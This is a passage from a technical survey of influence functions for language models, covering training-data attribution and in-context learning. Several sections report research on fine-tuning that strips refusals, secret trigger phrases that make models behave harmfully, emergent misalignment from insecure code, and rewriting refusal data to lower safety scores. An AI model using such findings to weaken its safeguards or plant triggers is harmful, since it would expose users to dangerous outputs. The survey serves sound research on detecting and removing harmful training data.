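Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew more about which training data had taught the model a behaviour. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence that their filter flagged as having it. They trained one model on the full data and another without those sentences, using the same starting weights. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because this difference suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the property. They then calculated influence scores on the first model and checked whether the removed sentences ranked near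 the top.

The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed in one respect. A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods on the largest training sets.

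| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Influence, best method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
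| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | The same kind of pair | 26% | Lower |

Even the lower figures are well above chance for facts, since very few of the roughly 5 million sentences mention both halves of a given fact. But for a typical fact, most of the top ten sentences would not contain it.

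BM25's results depend heavily on the scoring method. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so after subtracting one score from the other, only matches on those words count, and BM25 finds the right word every time. With facts, the subtraction removes the half that both versions share, so BM25 ranks a sentence that mentions only France about as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues used the correct version alone, which is consistent with its earlier win over TrackStar.

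The sentences that counted as misses were often relevant too. For reflexive pronouns, the model could learn to match a pronoun to its subject from a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a related study by Dai and colleagues (2026), who removed influential sentences that a grammatical filter had not caught. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of this indirect evidence affects the model.

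Facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that supported each fact lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other met the conditions for the test. The models had apparently learned, or could guess, many facts from other text.

### Harmful examples in a fine-tuning set

The most negative results come from fine-tuning. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for Llama 2 and Mistral (about 7 billion weights each) on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of harmful requests. It complied with 91% after fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples, and with 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were almost certainly responsible for the increase to 91%.

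They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and asked which training example had the most influence on each. The table shows how often that example was one of the 20 harmful ones. The influence methods were LiSSA, DataInf and a plain product of gradients. The alternative compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading each text.

| Harmful and harmless examples | Chance | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, hidden states | Mistral, influence | Mistral, hidden states |
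|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| 20 and 60 | 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 98.3% |
| 20 and 230 | 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |

With 230 harmless examples, all three influence methods did worse than chance on Llama 2. Random guessing would have been right 8% of the time, so a method that scored 0.1% almost always ranked a harmless example first. In one case, two of the methods traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. A few harmless examples with unusually large gradients could cause this, because the methods did not adjust for gradient size, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

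Comparing hidden states nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but with 230 harmless examples, only 16% of the top 20 for Mistral were harmful.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap on two other tasks. The first task was to identify which training examples belonged to the same class as a query. On Llama 2, influence methods were right 27% to 33% of the time for emotions and 98% to 99% for arithmetic problems, compared with 88.5% and 100% for hidden states. In the second, the training data contained several secret phrases that triggered harmful behaviour, and influence methods often failed to find examples with the right phrase.

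### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first blame errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product. They also argue that the damped inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and so barely affects the ranking, because an adapter's training loss has curvature in relatively few directions. This argument is not quite right, because training gradients tend to lie in those few directions, which the inverse shrinks. An accurate inverse could therefore change the ranking a great deal, and LiSSA may have matched the plain gradient dot product only because its approximation was poor.

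Their second explanation is that nobody can say exactly when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods had low accuracy that varied between checkpoints, while the accuracy of hidden states stayed high. This fits the known problem that the original formula assumes the model has reached a minimum of its training loss.

The third explanation is more fundamental. Influence functions estimate how an example changes the weights, and Li and colleagues argue that changing the weights need not change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data barely affected how often the model complied with harmful requests, while the harmful data raised compliance by 91 percentage points.

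These figures show that distance alone predicts very little. An influence function also takes direction into account, because it multiplies the change in the weights by the query's gradient. If that gradient is (1, 0), a weight change of (0.13, 0) alters the loss by 0.13, while an equally long change of (0, 0.13) has no effect on it. The formula therefore allows two models whose weights have moved equally far to behave very differently.

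A narrower version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the formula predicts the loss on one answer, while researchers often care about a general behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. The loss on a harmful answer also depends on its vocabulary, length and layout. A training example could therefore score highly because it taught the model to write numbered lists, while other examples taught it to comply.

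### Deleting the top examples and training again

If high-scoring examples cause a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this for abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order.

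Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention. Sometimes abstention moved in the opposite direction to the prediction, and other changes in weight produced no clear trend.

The results changed when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were direct answers. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. One selected question was whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?". The original answer compared them confidently, so there was an obvious way to rewrite it as an example of abstaining.

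They repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B's refusal of harmful requests. The model normally scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test where higher scores are safer. Rewriting the examples that scored highest for supporting refusal, so that they encouraged compliance, lowered this to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. Deleting the high-scoring examples left it at 0.83. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting high-scoring and random examples gave nearly the same result, 0.33 and 0.35.

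So the rankings found examples related to the behaviour, but did not predict the effect of removing them, which is what an influence function is supposed to estimate. Redundancy may explain the difference. If hundreds of other examples teach the same behaviour, deleting some changes little, while rewriting them adds examples that contradict the rest.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) reported a similar failure for a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned an adapter for OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits of the resulting assistant, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and refusing requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with methods based on the model's internal states, and by asking another language model to read each one. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of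 examples and trained again.

Whichever method selected the examples, removing them weakened hardly any of the habits, apart from refusal, more than removing random examples did. For example, the assistant often told upset users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording of that kind, but removing 10% of the examples did not make the phrase less common.

### Replacing the query with a concept

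One answer to these criticisms is to stop using the loss on a particular text as the target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure influence on a concept inside the model instead. They start with a direction v in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil" or flattering the user. One way to find it is to train a simple classifier on the hidden states. If a(q, θ) is the model's hidden state for query *q*, then the strength of the concept is

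f(q, θ) = vᵀ a(q, θ)

The influence of a training example z on the concept is

−∇f(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the usual formula with f in place of the query's loss. With the minus sign, a positive score means giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using four fine-tuning datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were bad, containing objectionable opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the models and had another language model rate how evil the answers were.

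Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the rest better than ordinary influence functions did on every dataset. The scores also showed differences among the harmful examples. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as large.

The concept direction may matter more than the influence calculation. Kowal and colleagues simplify their formula in steps. First they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. Next they ignore differences in how the weights affect the hidden states of the query and the training example. Then they replace the training gradient with the difference between the hidden states for the training answer and for the model's own answer. Finally, they leave out the model's own answer. This gives the simplest version, vᵀa(z), which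 they call a vector filter and which measures only how strongly the concept is present in the training example.

The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The filter did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, as with medical advice and opinions. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which do not look evil, and the gradient-based methods were more reliable there.

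The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, although that difference was within the margin of error.

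### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what the scores should find. Sindlinger and colleagues had their best results with a pattern that depends on a few specific words, such as "few" after "there are". A general habit, such as presenting both sides of an issue, doesn't depend on specific words, and almost any example of a helpful answer might contribute to it. Ruis and colleagues lowered accuracy on specific tasks by removing data, while Rosser and Lee tried to remove broad habits and mostly failed.

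The stage of training matters too. Pretraining starts from random weights, so whatever the model knows must come from the data. A model that reaches fine-tuning already has many abilities and habits, and the new examples may only bring them out. Rosser and Lee think this happened in their experiment, because training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, though not refusal. Removing the top examples worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less text resembling an assistant's answers. If the model had a habit before fine-tuning, no fine-tuning example contributed much to it, and ranking those examples cannot find the real source.

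Researchers also use different standards of truth. Li and colleagues count a result as correct if it has the right label, and Sindlinger and colleagues if it has the right property. Luo and colleagues require a change in behaviour after retraining. These standards can give different answers about the same data. In a second experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. This made the model give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

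| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in hidden states | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than the method based on changes in hidden states, but the model gave twice as many misaligned answers after EK-FAC's removals as after the other method's. EK-FAC was clearly better than random removal at finding examples labelled risky, yet the rate of misaligned answers was only 1.8 points lower. The model gave 800 answers in each test, so that gap could easily be chance.

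Finally, the share of relevant examples can determine whether influence methods work. The methods that failed with 20 harmful examples in 250 had been right more than 80% of the time with 20 in 40. Half the examples in each of Kowal and colleagues' four test datasets were also bad, so Concept Influence's success there does not show that it could find a handful of harmful examples in a large collection. Their closest test of this used the OpenAssistant data, where the simple filter beat both kinds of influence function.

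## Why does the method fail for examples placed in a prompt?

Removing an example from the training data would slightly change the weights that training produces. Influence functions estimate the effect of this change, though often inaccurately. Removing a demonstration from a prompt can completely change the answer, but it does not change the weights. The effect that influence functions estimate is therefore exactly zero for every demonstration, however well the Hessian is approximated.

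### The missing link

An influence score combines two links, one from the example to the trained weights and one from the weights to the query's loss:

rate of change of the query's loss = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ × (dθ̂/dε)

The second factor, dθ̂/dε, equals −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) only if the example's loss is a term in the training objective. A demonstration's loss is not in that objective, because training ended before the user wrote the prompt. The prompt doesn't change the trained weights, so dθ̂/dε is zero, and so is its product with the query's gradient.

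The demonstration affects the answer by another route. The loss of a prompted model depends on its weights and on the context C, the text that comes before the query. Suppose a number ε controls how strongly one demonstration is present in C. Then

dL/dε = (the effect through C) + ∇L(q | C, θ̂)ᵀ (dθ̂/dε)

An influence function computes only the last term, which is zero, while the demonstration's whole effect is in the other term. In the film-review prompt from the first section, for example, removing the second review raised the loss by about 0.4, but the review's influence through the weights is zero.

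A demonstration may also appear in the training data, as a much-quoted film review might. The training copy then has an influence score like any other training passage, but that score describes the effect of training on the copy. The model would have learned from it even if no user had ever put the review in a prompt.

*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) describes learning from context as changing the test input, and learning in the weights as changing the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, from data attribution, which scores training examples. By these definitions, a demonstration in a prompt is part of the input, even though it looks like a training example.

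The argument concerns the model's trained, stored weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a context can be written as a temporary change to some of the weights, but even in that description the stored weights stay the same. The next section discusses this result.

### The gradient exists

The gradients in the influence formula can be computed for examples in a prompt. A demonstration is a piece of text with a correct output, so anyone with access to the weights can compute its loss and the gradient of that loss, using the same software as in training. The query has a gradient as well, and the Hessian comes from the training data. From these the formula returns a number, usually not zero. It is therefore wrong, taken literally, to say that "there is no 'gradient' for ICL" (in-context learning), as the conference slides for *DETAIL*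 do, or that the gradients "cannot be computed", as Benihaddadene and colleagues do. The paper on *DETAIL* more carefully says only that the definition "cannot be directly applied".

For an example outside the training data, the influence score estimates how much the loss on the query would fall if the developers added the example to the training data with the same weight as the others. This is equivalent to estimating the effect of fine-tuning the model very slightly on the example. LESS uses a related score to choose fine-tuning data. But the influence score doesn't explain why a model gave a certain answer when the example was in its prompt, because the model was not fine-tuned on that example.

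An example's effect in training may still be related to its effect in a prompt. Vinay M.S., Van and Wu (2024), in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, score candidate examples by their influence on a small classifier, then place the best ones in a language model's prompt. They expect examples that are informative for training to also make good demonstrations. This may often be true, but the influence formula does not guarantee it, and the two effects can have opposite signs.

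### Helpful in the prompt, harmful in training

Here is an invented prompt about a hospital rota:

> Ana and Ben take turns on the night shift.
>
> Night: Monday. On duty: Ana
>
> Night: Tuesday. On duty:

The correct answer is "Ben", and the line about Monday is the demonstration. Suppose a toy model gives each name a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It has one adjustable weight, w, which it adds to Ana's score. Both scores and w start at 0. The model applies the rule about taking turns by subtracting 2 from the score of whoever worked the night before.

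Without the line about Monday, the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. With the line, Ana's score drops to −2, the probability of "Ben" rises to 0.881, and the loss falls to 0.127. The demonstration helps, with a leave-one-out effect of +0.566.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on the line about Monday instead. The model gives "Ana" a probability of 0.5 there, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.05. This makes "Ana" a slightly more probable answer for any night. The loss on the question about Tuesday rises from 0.693 to 0.718 if the prompt leaves out the line about Monday, and from 0.127 to 0.133 if the prompt still includes it.

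The influence formula gets the sign of this second effect right. The query's gradient is 0.5 without the demonstration in the prompt and 0.119 with it. Multiplying either gradient by −0.5 and dividing by a positive curvature gives a negative number. So the formula would label the demonstration harmful, although the model answers correctly only with the demonstration in the prompt.

Something similar happens in real models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a dataset of invented celebrities, each with a one-sentence description. In the dataset, the name of each celebrity used in the test always came before the description. The test reversed this order by giving the model a description and having it pick the right name from four. A model that had not seen the data scored near chance. With the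 entire dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, its accuracy was close to zero.

The same data therefore raised accuracy when placed in the prompt and lowered it when used for fine-tuning. Accuracy fell below chance because the dataset also described other celebrities, sometimes with the name at the end of the sentence, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce there. The experiment measured the effect of the whole dataset, so it does not show that any single sentence helped in the prompt and did harm in training. The result is consistent with what Grosse and colleagues found with their invented country, where training sentences that put the name first had little influence on a query that put it last. Fine-tuning does not always fail at reversal, however. When Lampinen and colleagues embedded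 the facts in a larger, consistent hierarchy of invented categories, the model answered reversed questions somewhat better than chance with fine-tuning alone.

A text can also lower performance when placed in the prompt but raise it when used for training. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) reports that an AI agent built on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded at 51.4% of its tasks. Adding a summary text to its prompt lowered this to 49.3%, while training an adapter on the same text raised it to 54.3%. The proposed explanation is that text in the prompt competes for the model's attention with the growing record of what the agent has done so far. The drop is only 2.1 points, so this is weaker evidence than the celebrity test.

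*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on artificial languages with known grammar rules. Models generalised similarly from both, but the similarity shrank as more examples helped them learn the language better.

### Methods that really change the weights

Some attribution methods train the model instead of using a formula, but they have the same problem. DABGO, for example, trains copies of the model towards and away from the query, and it can be run on a demonstration. In the rota example, training towards "Ben" would raise the loss on the line about Monday, and training away from "Ben" would lower it. The scores in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* have no sign, so the line would count as influential. That would show that fine-tuning on the query changes the model's loss on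 the demonstration, but it would not show what the demonstration did in the prompt.

Methods that follow the training run assign zero influence to a demonstration in the prompt. TracIn, for instance, counts only the training steps that used an example, and no step used the demonstration. Even complete retraining without the demonstration would produce the same model, because the demonstration was never in the training data.

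### Three cases

Prompting does not rule out influence functions altogether. It depends on what one wants to trace the output back to.

| Source of the effect | Output to explain | Example question | Does the standard method apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | An answer to a prompt without demonstrations | Which passages taught the model this fact? | Yes |
| A training example | An answer to a prompt with demonstrations | Which passages taught the model to use demonstrations like these? | Yes, with the demonstrations as part of the query |
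| A demonstration | An answer to the prompt that contains it | Which film review made the model answer "positive"? | No, because the effect through the weights is always zero |

In the middle row, the demonstrations are text that comes before the answer, so the query's gradient is ∇L(q | C, θ̂). The rest of the calculation stays the same. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler version that compares gradients without a Hessian, to look for the pretraining passages that had helped OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, learn from demonstrations.

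For each of six classification tasks, they computed the gradient of the loss on 500 questions, each preceded by four demonstrations per class. From 2.5 million pretraining passages of 2,048 tokens, they selected the 400 whose gradients were most similar to this one. They then trained the model briefly on those passages and repeated the search with the updated model, up to five times.

Training on the selected passages improved the model's performance with demonstrations on some tasks. For detecting spam in text messages, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after training on random passages. On four of the six tasks, training on passages selected for that task beat training on random ones by more than one standard deviation. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the selected passages brought no gain on most tasks, and accuracy on spam fell slightly, from 44.4% to 43.8%.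 The training therefore seems to have improved the model's use of demonstrations more than its knowledge of the tasks. However, Han and colleagues reported the best of up to five rounds of selection, which somewhat favours their method.

The passages Han and colleagues found were no closer to the tasks in subject than random ones, but they contained more rare words, and the distant parts of the text gave less help than usual in predicting the next word. The researchers suggest that such difficult passages teach a model to use long contexts. But a search for these passages, however good, cannot show which demonstrations in a particular prompt decided the answer.

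### Other differences between a prompt and a training set

*DETAIL* lists three more reasons why existing attribution methods do not suit demonstrations: their order matters, each one consists of many tokens, and users need results quickly. Another complication, described by Benihaddadene and colleagues, is that removing one demonstration changes how the model processes the others.

Influence functions ignore the order of examples, because the training objective is an average of separate losses and is the same in any order. In a prompt, the position of an example can matter a great deal. In the experiments in *DETAIL*, accuracy was much higher when one wrongly labelled example among 20 demonstrations was near the start or the end than when it was in the middle. Reordering the demonstrations improved the accuracy of Vicuna-7B by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points on three tasks. With GPT-3.5, reordering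 helped by 2 to 3 points when three of the labels were wrong, but made almost no difference when all of them were right. Trajectory-based methods take the order of training into account, so this objection applies less to them.

Demonstrations contain many tokens, which can be a problem for feature attribution, the methods designed for inputs. Influence functions avoid it because they treat a whole passage as one example, adding up or averaging the losses on its tokens. Feature attribution usually scores tokens one at a time, and the sum of those scores may not capture what a demonstration contributes as a whole. *DETAIL* tested this by removing the 10 lowest-scoring of 20 demonstrations. When the scores came from integrated gradients, a common method for scoring tokens, the models were about as accurate as after removing 10 at random (65.8% against 65.4% on one task and 45.8% against 46.9%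 on another). Demonstrations fall between the two families of methods because they are part of the input but work as whole examples.

Speed is a practical difficulty. An audit of training data can take days, but a user expects a response to a prompt within seconds. Integrated gradients took between 8 and 20 minutes to score one set of 20 demonstrations on a single GPU. Faster hardware or software could reduce this time, but the method would still fail because examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

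Removing an example from a prompt can change how the model processes the other examples, whereas removing a training example deletes one term from the average loss and leaves the other terms unchanged. Most language models process text from left to right, so each example in a prompt can affect only the text after it. If a prompt contains three film reviews followed by a query, removing the first review would change the model's activations for the other two reviews and the query, while removing the third would change only those for the query.

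Benihaddadene and colleagues measured this effect in TabICL, one of the tabular models they study. They removed one row at a time and recorded how much the model's internal representations of the remaining rows changed, as a share of their original size. The typical change was 2.9% with 512 rows in the context, 0.5% with 4,096, and 0.2% with 8,192. The change was 1.6 to 1.8 times as large when the removed row was mislabeled, and mislabeled rows are the ones people most want to find.

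Ignoring a change of half a percent may be reasonable for large tables, and the smallest context in this test had 512 rows. But many prompts for language models contain fewer than 20 demonstrations, so each one makes up a far larger share of the context. In such prompts, the interaction between demonstrations could be a large part of the effect.

### When the examples do train something

The argument against influence functions applies when a demonstration is not used to fit any parameters. Some methods that resemble prompting do use the examples to fit parameters, so the standard influence calculation is possible for them.

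The clearest case is prompt tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, keep the language model frozen and train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that goes before the input in place of ordinary words. In the notation of Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, the soft prompt P is the one that minimises

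−log p(y₁ | [P; x₁]) − … − log p(yₖ | [P; xₖ])

where each x is an input and y its correct output. Every example has its own term, as in ordinary training. If one example counts for more, the best P moves, and the influence formula applies with P in place of the weights. The model's own weights are as frozen as in ordinary prompting. What matters is that the examples determined P.

The calculation is also much smaller, because P contains so few numbers. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) applied TracIn to soft prompts of ten vectors for three models, the largest with 62 billion weights. Each example's gradient had at most 8,192 entries, so it did not need to be compressed. The task was to recognise offensive messages, and 30% of the 1,000 training examples had wrong labels. In each of ten rounds, the method took messages that the model had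 misclassified and reversed the labels of the 20 training examples that most often had the greatest influence on them.

Between 38% and 53% of the examples it chose had wrong labels, compared with about 20% for random choices and for choices by similarity of meaning. For T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, the wrong labels had lowered a measure of accuracy from 0.97 to 0.45 on one of the two datasets, and the corrections raised it to 0.76. So the scores helped identify which examples had done harm, although roughly half or more of the labels they flagged were correct.

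Test-time training is a more complicated case. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) turns the demonstrations into a small training set, temporarily updates the model's weights on it, then predicts with the updated weights. In the simplest version, each demonstration is an ordinary training example. If the final prompt leaves the demonstrations out, they affect the prediction only through the weights, and an influence function can estimate that effect.

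The version that Lu and colleagues describe keeps the demonstrations in the prompt as well. It trains the model to answer each one with the others as context, then gives it the query with all of them as context. Suppose we used this method on the three film reviews and wanted to know the effect of the second. Removing that review would delete its own training term, shorten the context in the terms for the other two reviews, and shorten the final prompt. A standard influence function changes only the weight of the review's own term, so it would capture only the first of these effects. One could add the changed contexts to the calculation, but it would still miss the effect of the shorter final prompt.

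Lu and colleagues propose another approach, context tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. One form of it runs the demonstrations through the model and saves the activations that the model's attention would use when processing later text. It then adjusts these activations by gradient descent to help the model answer each demonstration while that demonstration's own activations are hidden.

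The table compares these methods with ordinary prompting. Prefix tuning is like prompt tuning but adds trained vectors at every layer.

| Method | What the examples help to fit | Are the examples in the final prompt? | What an influence function can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors placed before the input | No | The whole effect |
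| Prefix tuning | Vectors at every layer | No | The whole effect |
| Test-time training with demonstrations kept | Temporary weights | Yes | Only part of the effect through the weights |
| Context tuning | The saved activations of the examples | Yes, as adjusted activations | Only part of the effect of the adjustment |

Even where the table lists "the whole effect", the usual doubts about convergence and curvature remain. Context tuning adds another problem, because a demonstration also supplies the starting values for the adjustment. An influence function uses only the final values and assumes that the starting values don't matter. If the adjustment lasts only a few steps, most of the demonstration's effect may still come from the starting values. Differentiating through every step, as MAGIC does for ordinary training, could in principle account for them too.

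## Does a prompt cause a hidden weight update inside the model?

Influence functions do not apply to ordinary prompting, because the model does not fit any parameters to the demonstrations. That would change if one theory of in-context learning were correct. According to this theory, a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, trains a small model inside its activations as it reads the demonstrations. The small model's weights exist for a single run and depend on the demonstrations much as ordinary weights depend on training data.

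### One attention layer as one training step

The simplest case comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each demonstration is a list of numbers xᵢ with a numerical label yᵢ. The small model predicts w · x, the dot product of an input with its weights w. Its loss, summed over the demonstrations, is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

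The gradient is Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, which at w = 0 is just −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent from zero, with step size η, therefore gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a query with input x_q, the prediction is

w · x_q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

So each label counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the query's.

A transformer's attention layer can compute the same sum. The layer turns each demonstration into two vectors, a key and a value, and turns the query into a third vector, whose dot product with each key measures how well they match. It then adds up the values, weighted by these matches. Standard attention passes the dot products through a softmax to get the weights, while linear attention uses them directly. If the key is xᵢ, the value is ηyᵢ and the query's vector is x_q, linear attention returns the sum above. The output is the same as if the layer had computed a gradient and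 stored w, although it does neither.

Suppose the step size is 0.5. Demonstration A has input (1, 0) and label 2, demonstration B has input (0, 1) and label 4, and the query is (1, 1). The step gives w = 0.5 × [(2, 0) + (0, 4)] = (1, 2), so the prediction is 3. Without B, w is (1, 0) and the prediction is 1. Without A, w is (0, 2) and the prediction is 2. A therefore contributes 1 and B contributes 2, which add up to the full prediction of 3.

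In this case, gradients give the exact leave-one-out effect of a demonstration in a prompt, because the prediction is linear in w. The calculation is the same one TracIn makes for a single training step.

The result depends on how the loss is scaled. Von Oswald and colleagues average it over the N demonstrations, which makes the step size η/N. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that η/N would have to change with the length of the prompt, although it is part of the layer's fixed weights. A fixed step size is convenient for attribution, because if removing B also doubled the step size, the prediction would fall only to 2, and B would seem to contribute 1.

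### What softmax and depth change

Softmax attention turns the sum into a weighted average. In the example, both inputs have a dot product of 1 with the query, so the softmax gives each demonstration a weight of one half. If the values are the labels, the output is again 3. Without B, all the weight goes to A and the output is 2, and without A it is 4. B now contributes 1 and A contributes −1. These contributions add up to 0 instead of 3 because removing one demonstration changes the weight of the other.

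Adding a second layer has a similar result even without a softmax. Stacked linear attention layers can carry out several gradient steps, and from the second step on, the gradient for one demonstration depends on how the others have already changed w. Suppose B's input is (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). After one step the prediction is 5, with 1 from A and 4 from B. After two steps it is 3.5. Repeating both steps without A gives 4, and repeating them without B gives 1.5. A's effect on the prediction has therefore changed from 1 to −0.5, and B's from 4 to 2.

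With text, nobody knows what x, y and w are, either. The derivation needs each input and its label in one token, but a film review has dozens of tokens and its label comes after them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer could learn to merge an input with the label next to it and then carry out one gradient step, though they could train it only when the first layer had a softmax. This shows how inputs and labels might come to share a token, but only for regression problems where both were already numbers.

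### Transformers trained on regression

The best evidence for the theory comes from small transformers trained only on prompts of regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten demonstrations each, then compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two had almost identical predictions and sensitivity to changes in the query. They also had the same loss on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the layer's weights matched those in the derivation.

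Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature. The match was worse with softmax attention and the normalisation used in standard transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain "only a limited part of a complex process".

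Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved part of this. For one linear attention layer and random regression problems, the weights that minimise the training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. If the inputs have variance λⱼ in direction j and there are n demonstrations, that step size is

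1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λⱼ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

With ten demonstrations and two directions whose variances are 4 and 1, the step sizes are 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of demonstrations grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. For this kind of regression, those are also the entries of the inverse Hessian, so a form of curvature correction appears without anyone designing it. The last term in the formula acts like damping when there are few demonstrations.

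However, this correction uses the average curvature over all the problems seen in training. It is fixed in the layer's weights before the prompt arrives, so it is the same whether the prompt's inputs all point in one direction or are spread out. An influence function would need the curvature of the demonstrations in the prompt. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain points where the gradient of the training loss is zero correspond to several such steps. Their experiments with three layers suggest that training reaches these points.

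Transformers may also learn from a prompt by methods other than plain gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out either gradient descent or ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients. The transformers they trained behaved like gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the model's depth and the noise in the data. Larger models came closer to the statistically best predictor. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which measures the similarity of inputs with something other than a plain dot product.

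### Evidence from pretrained language models

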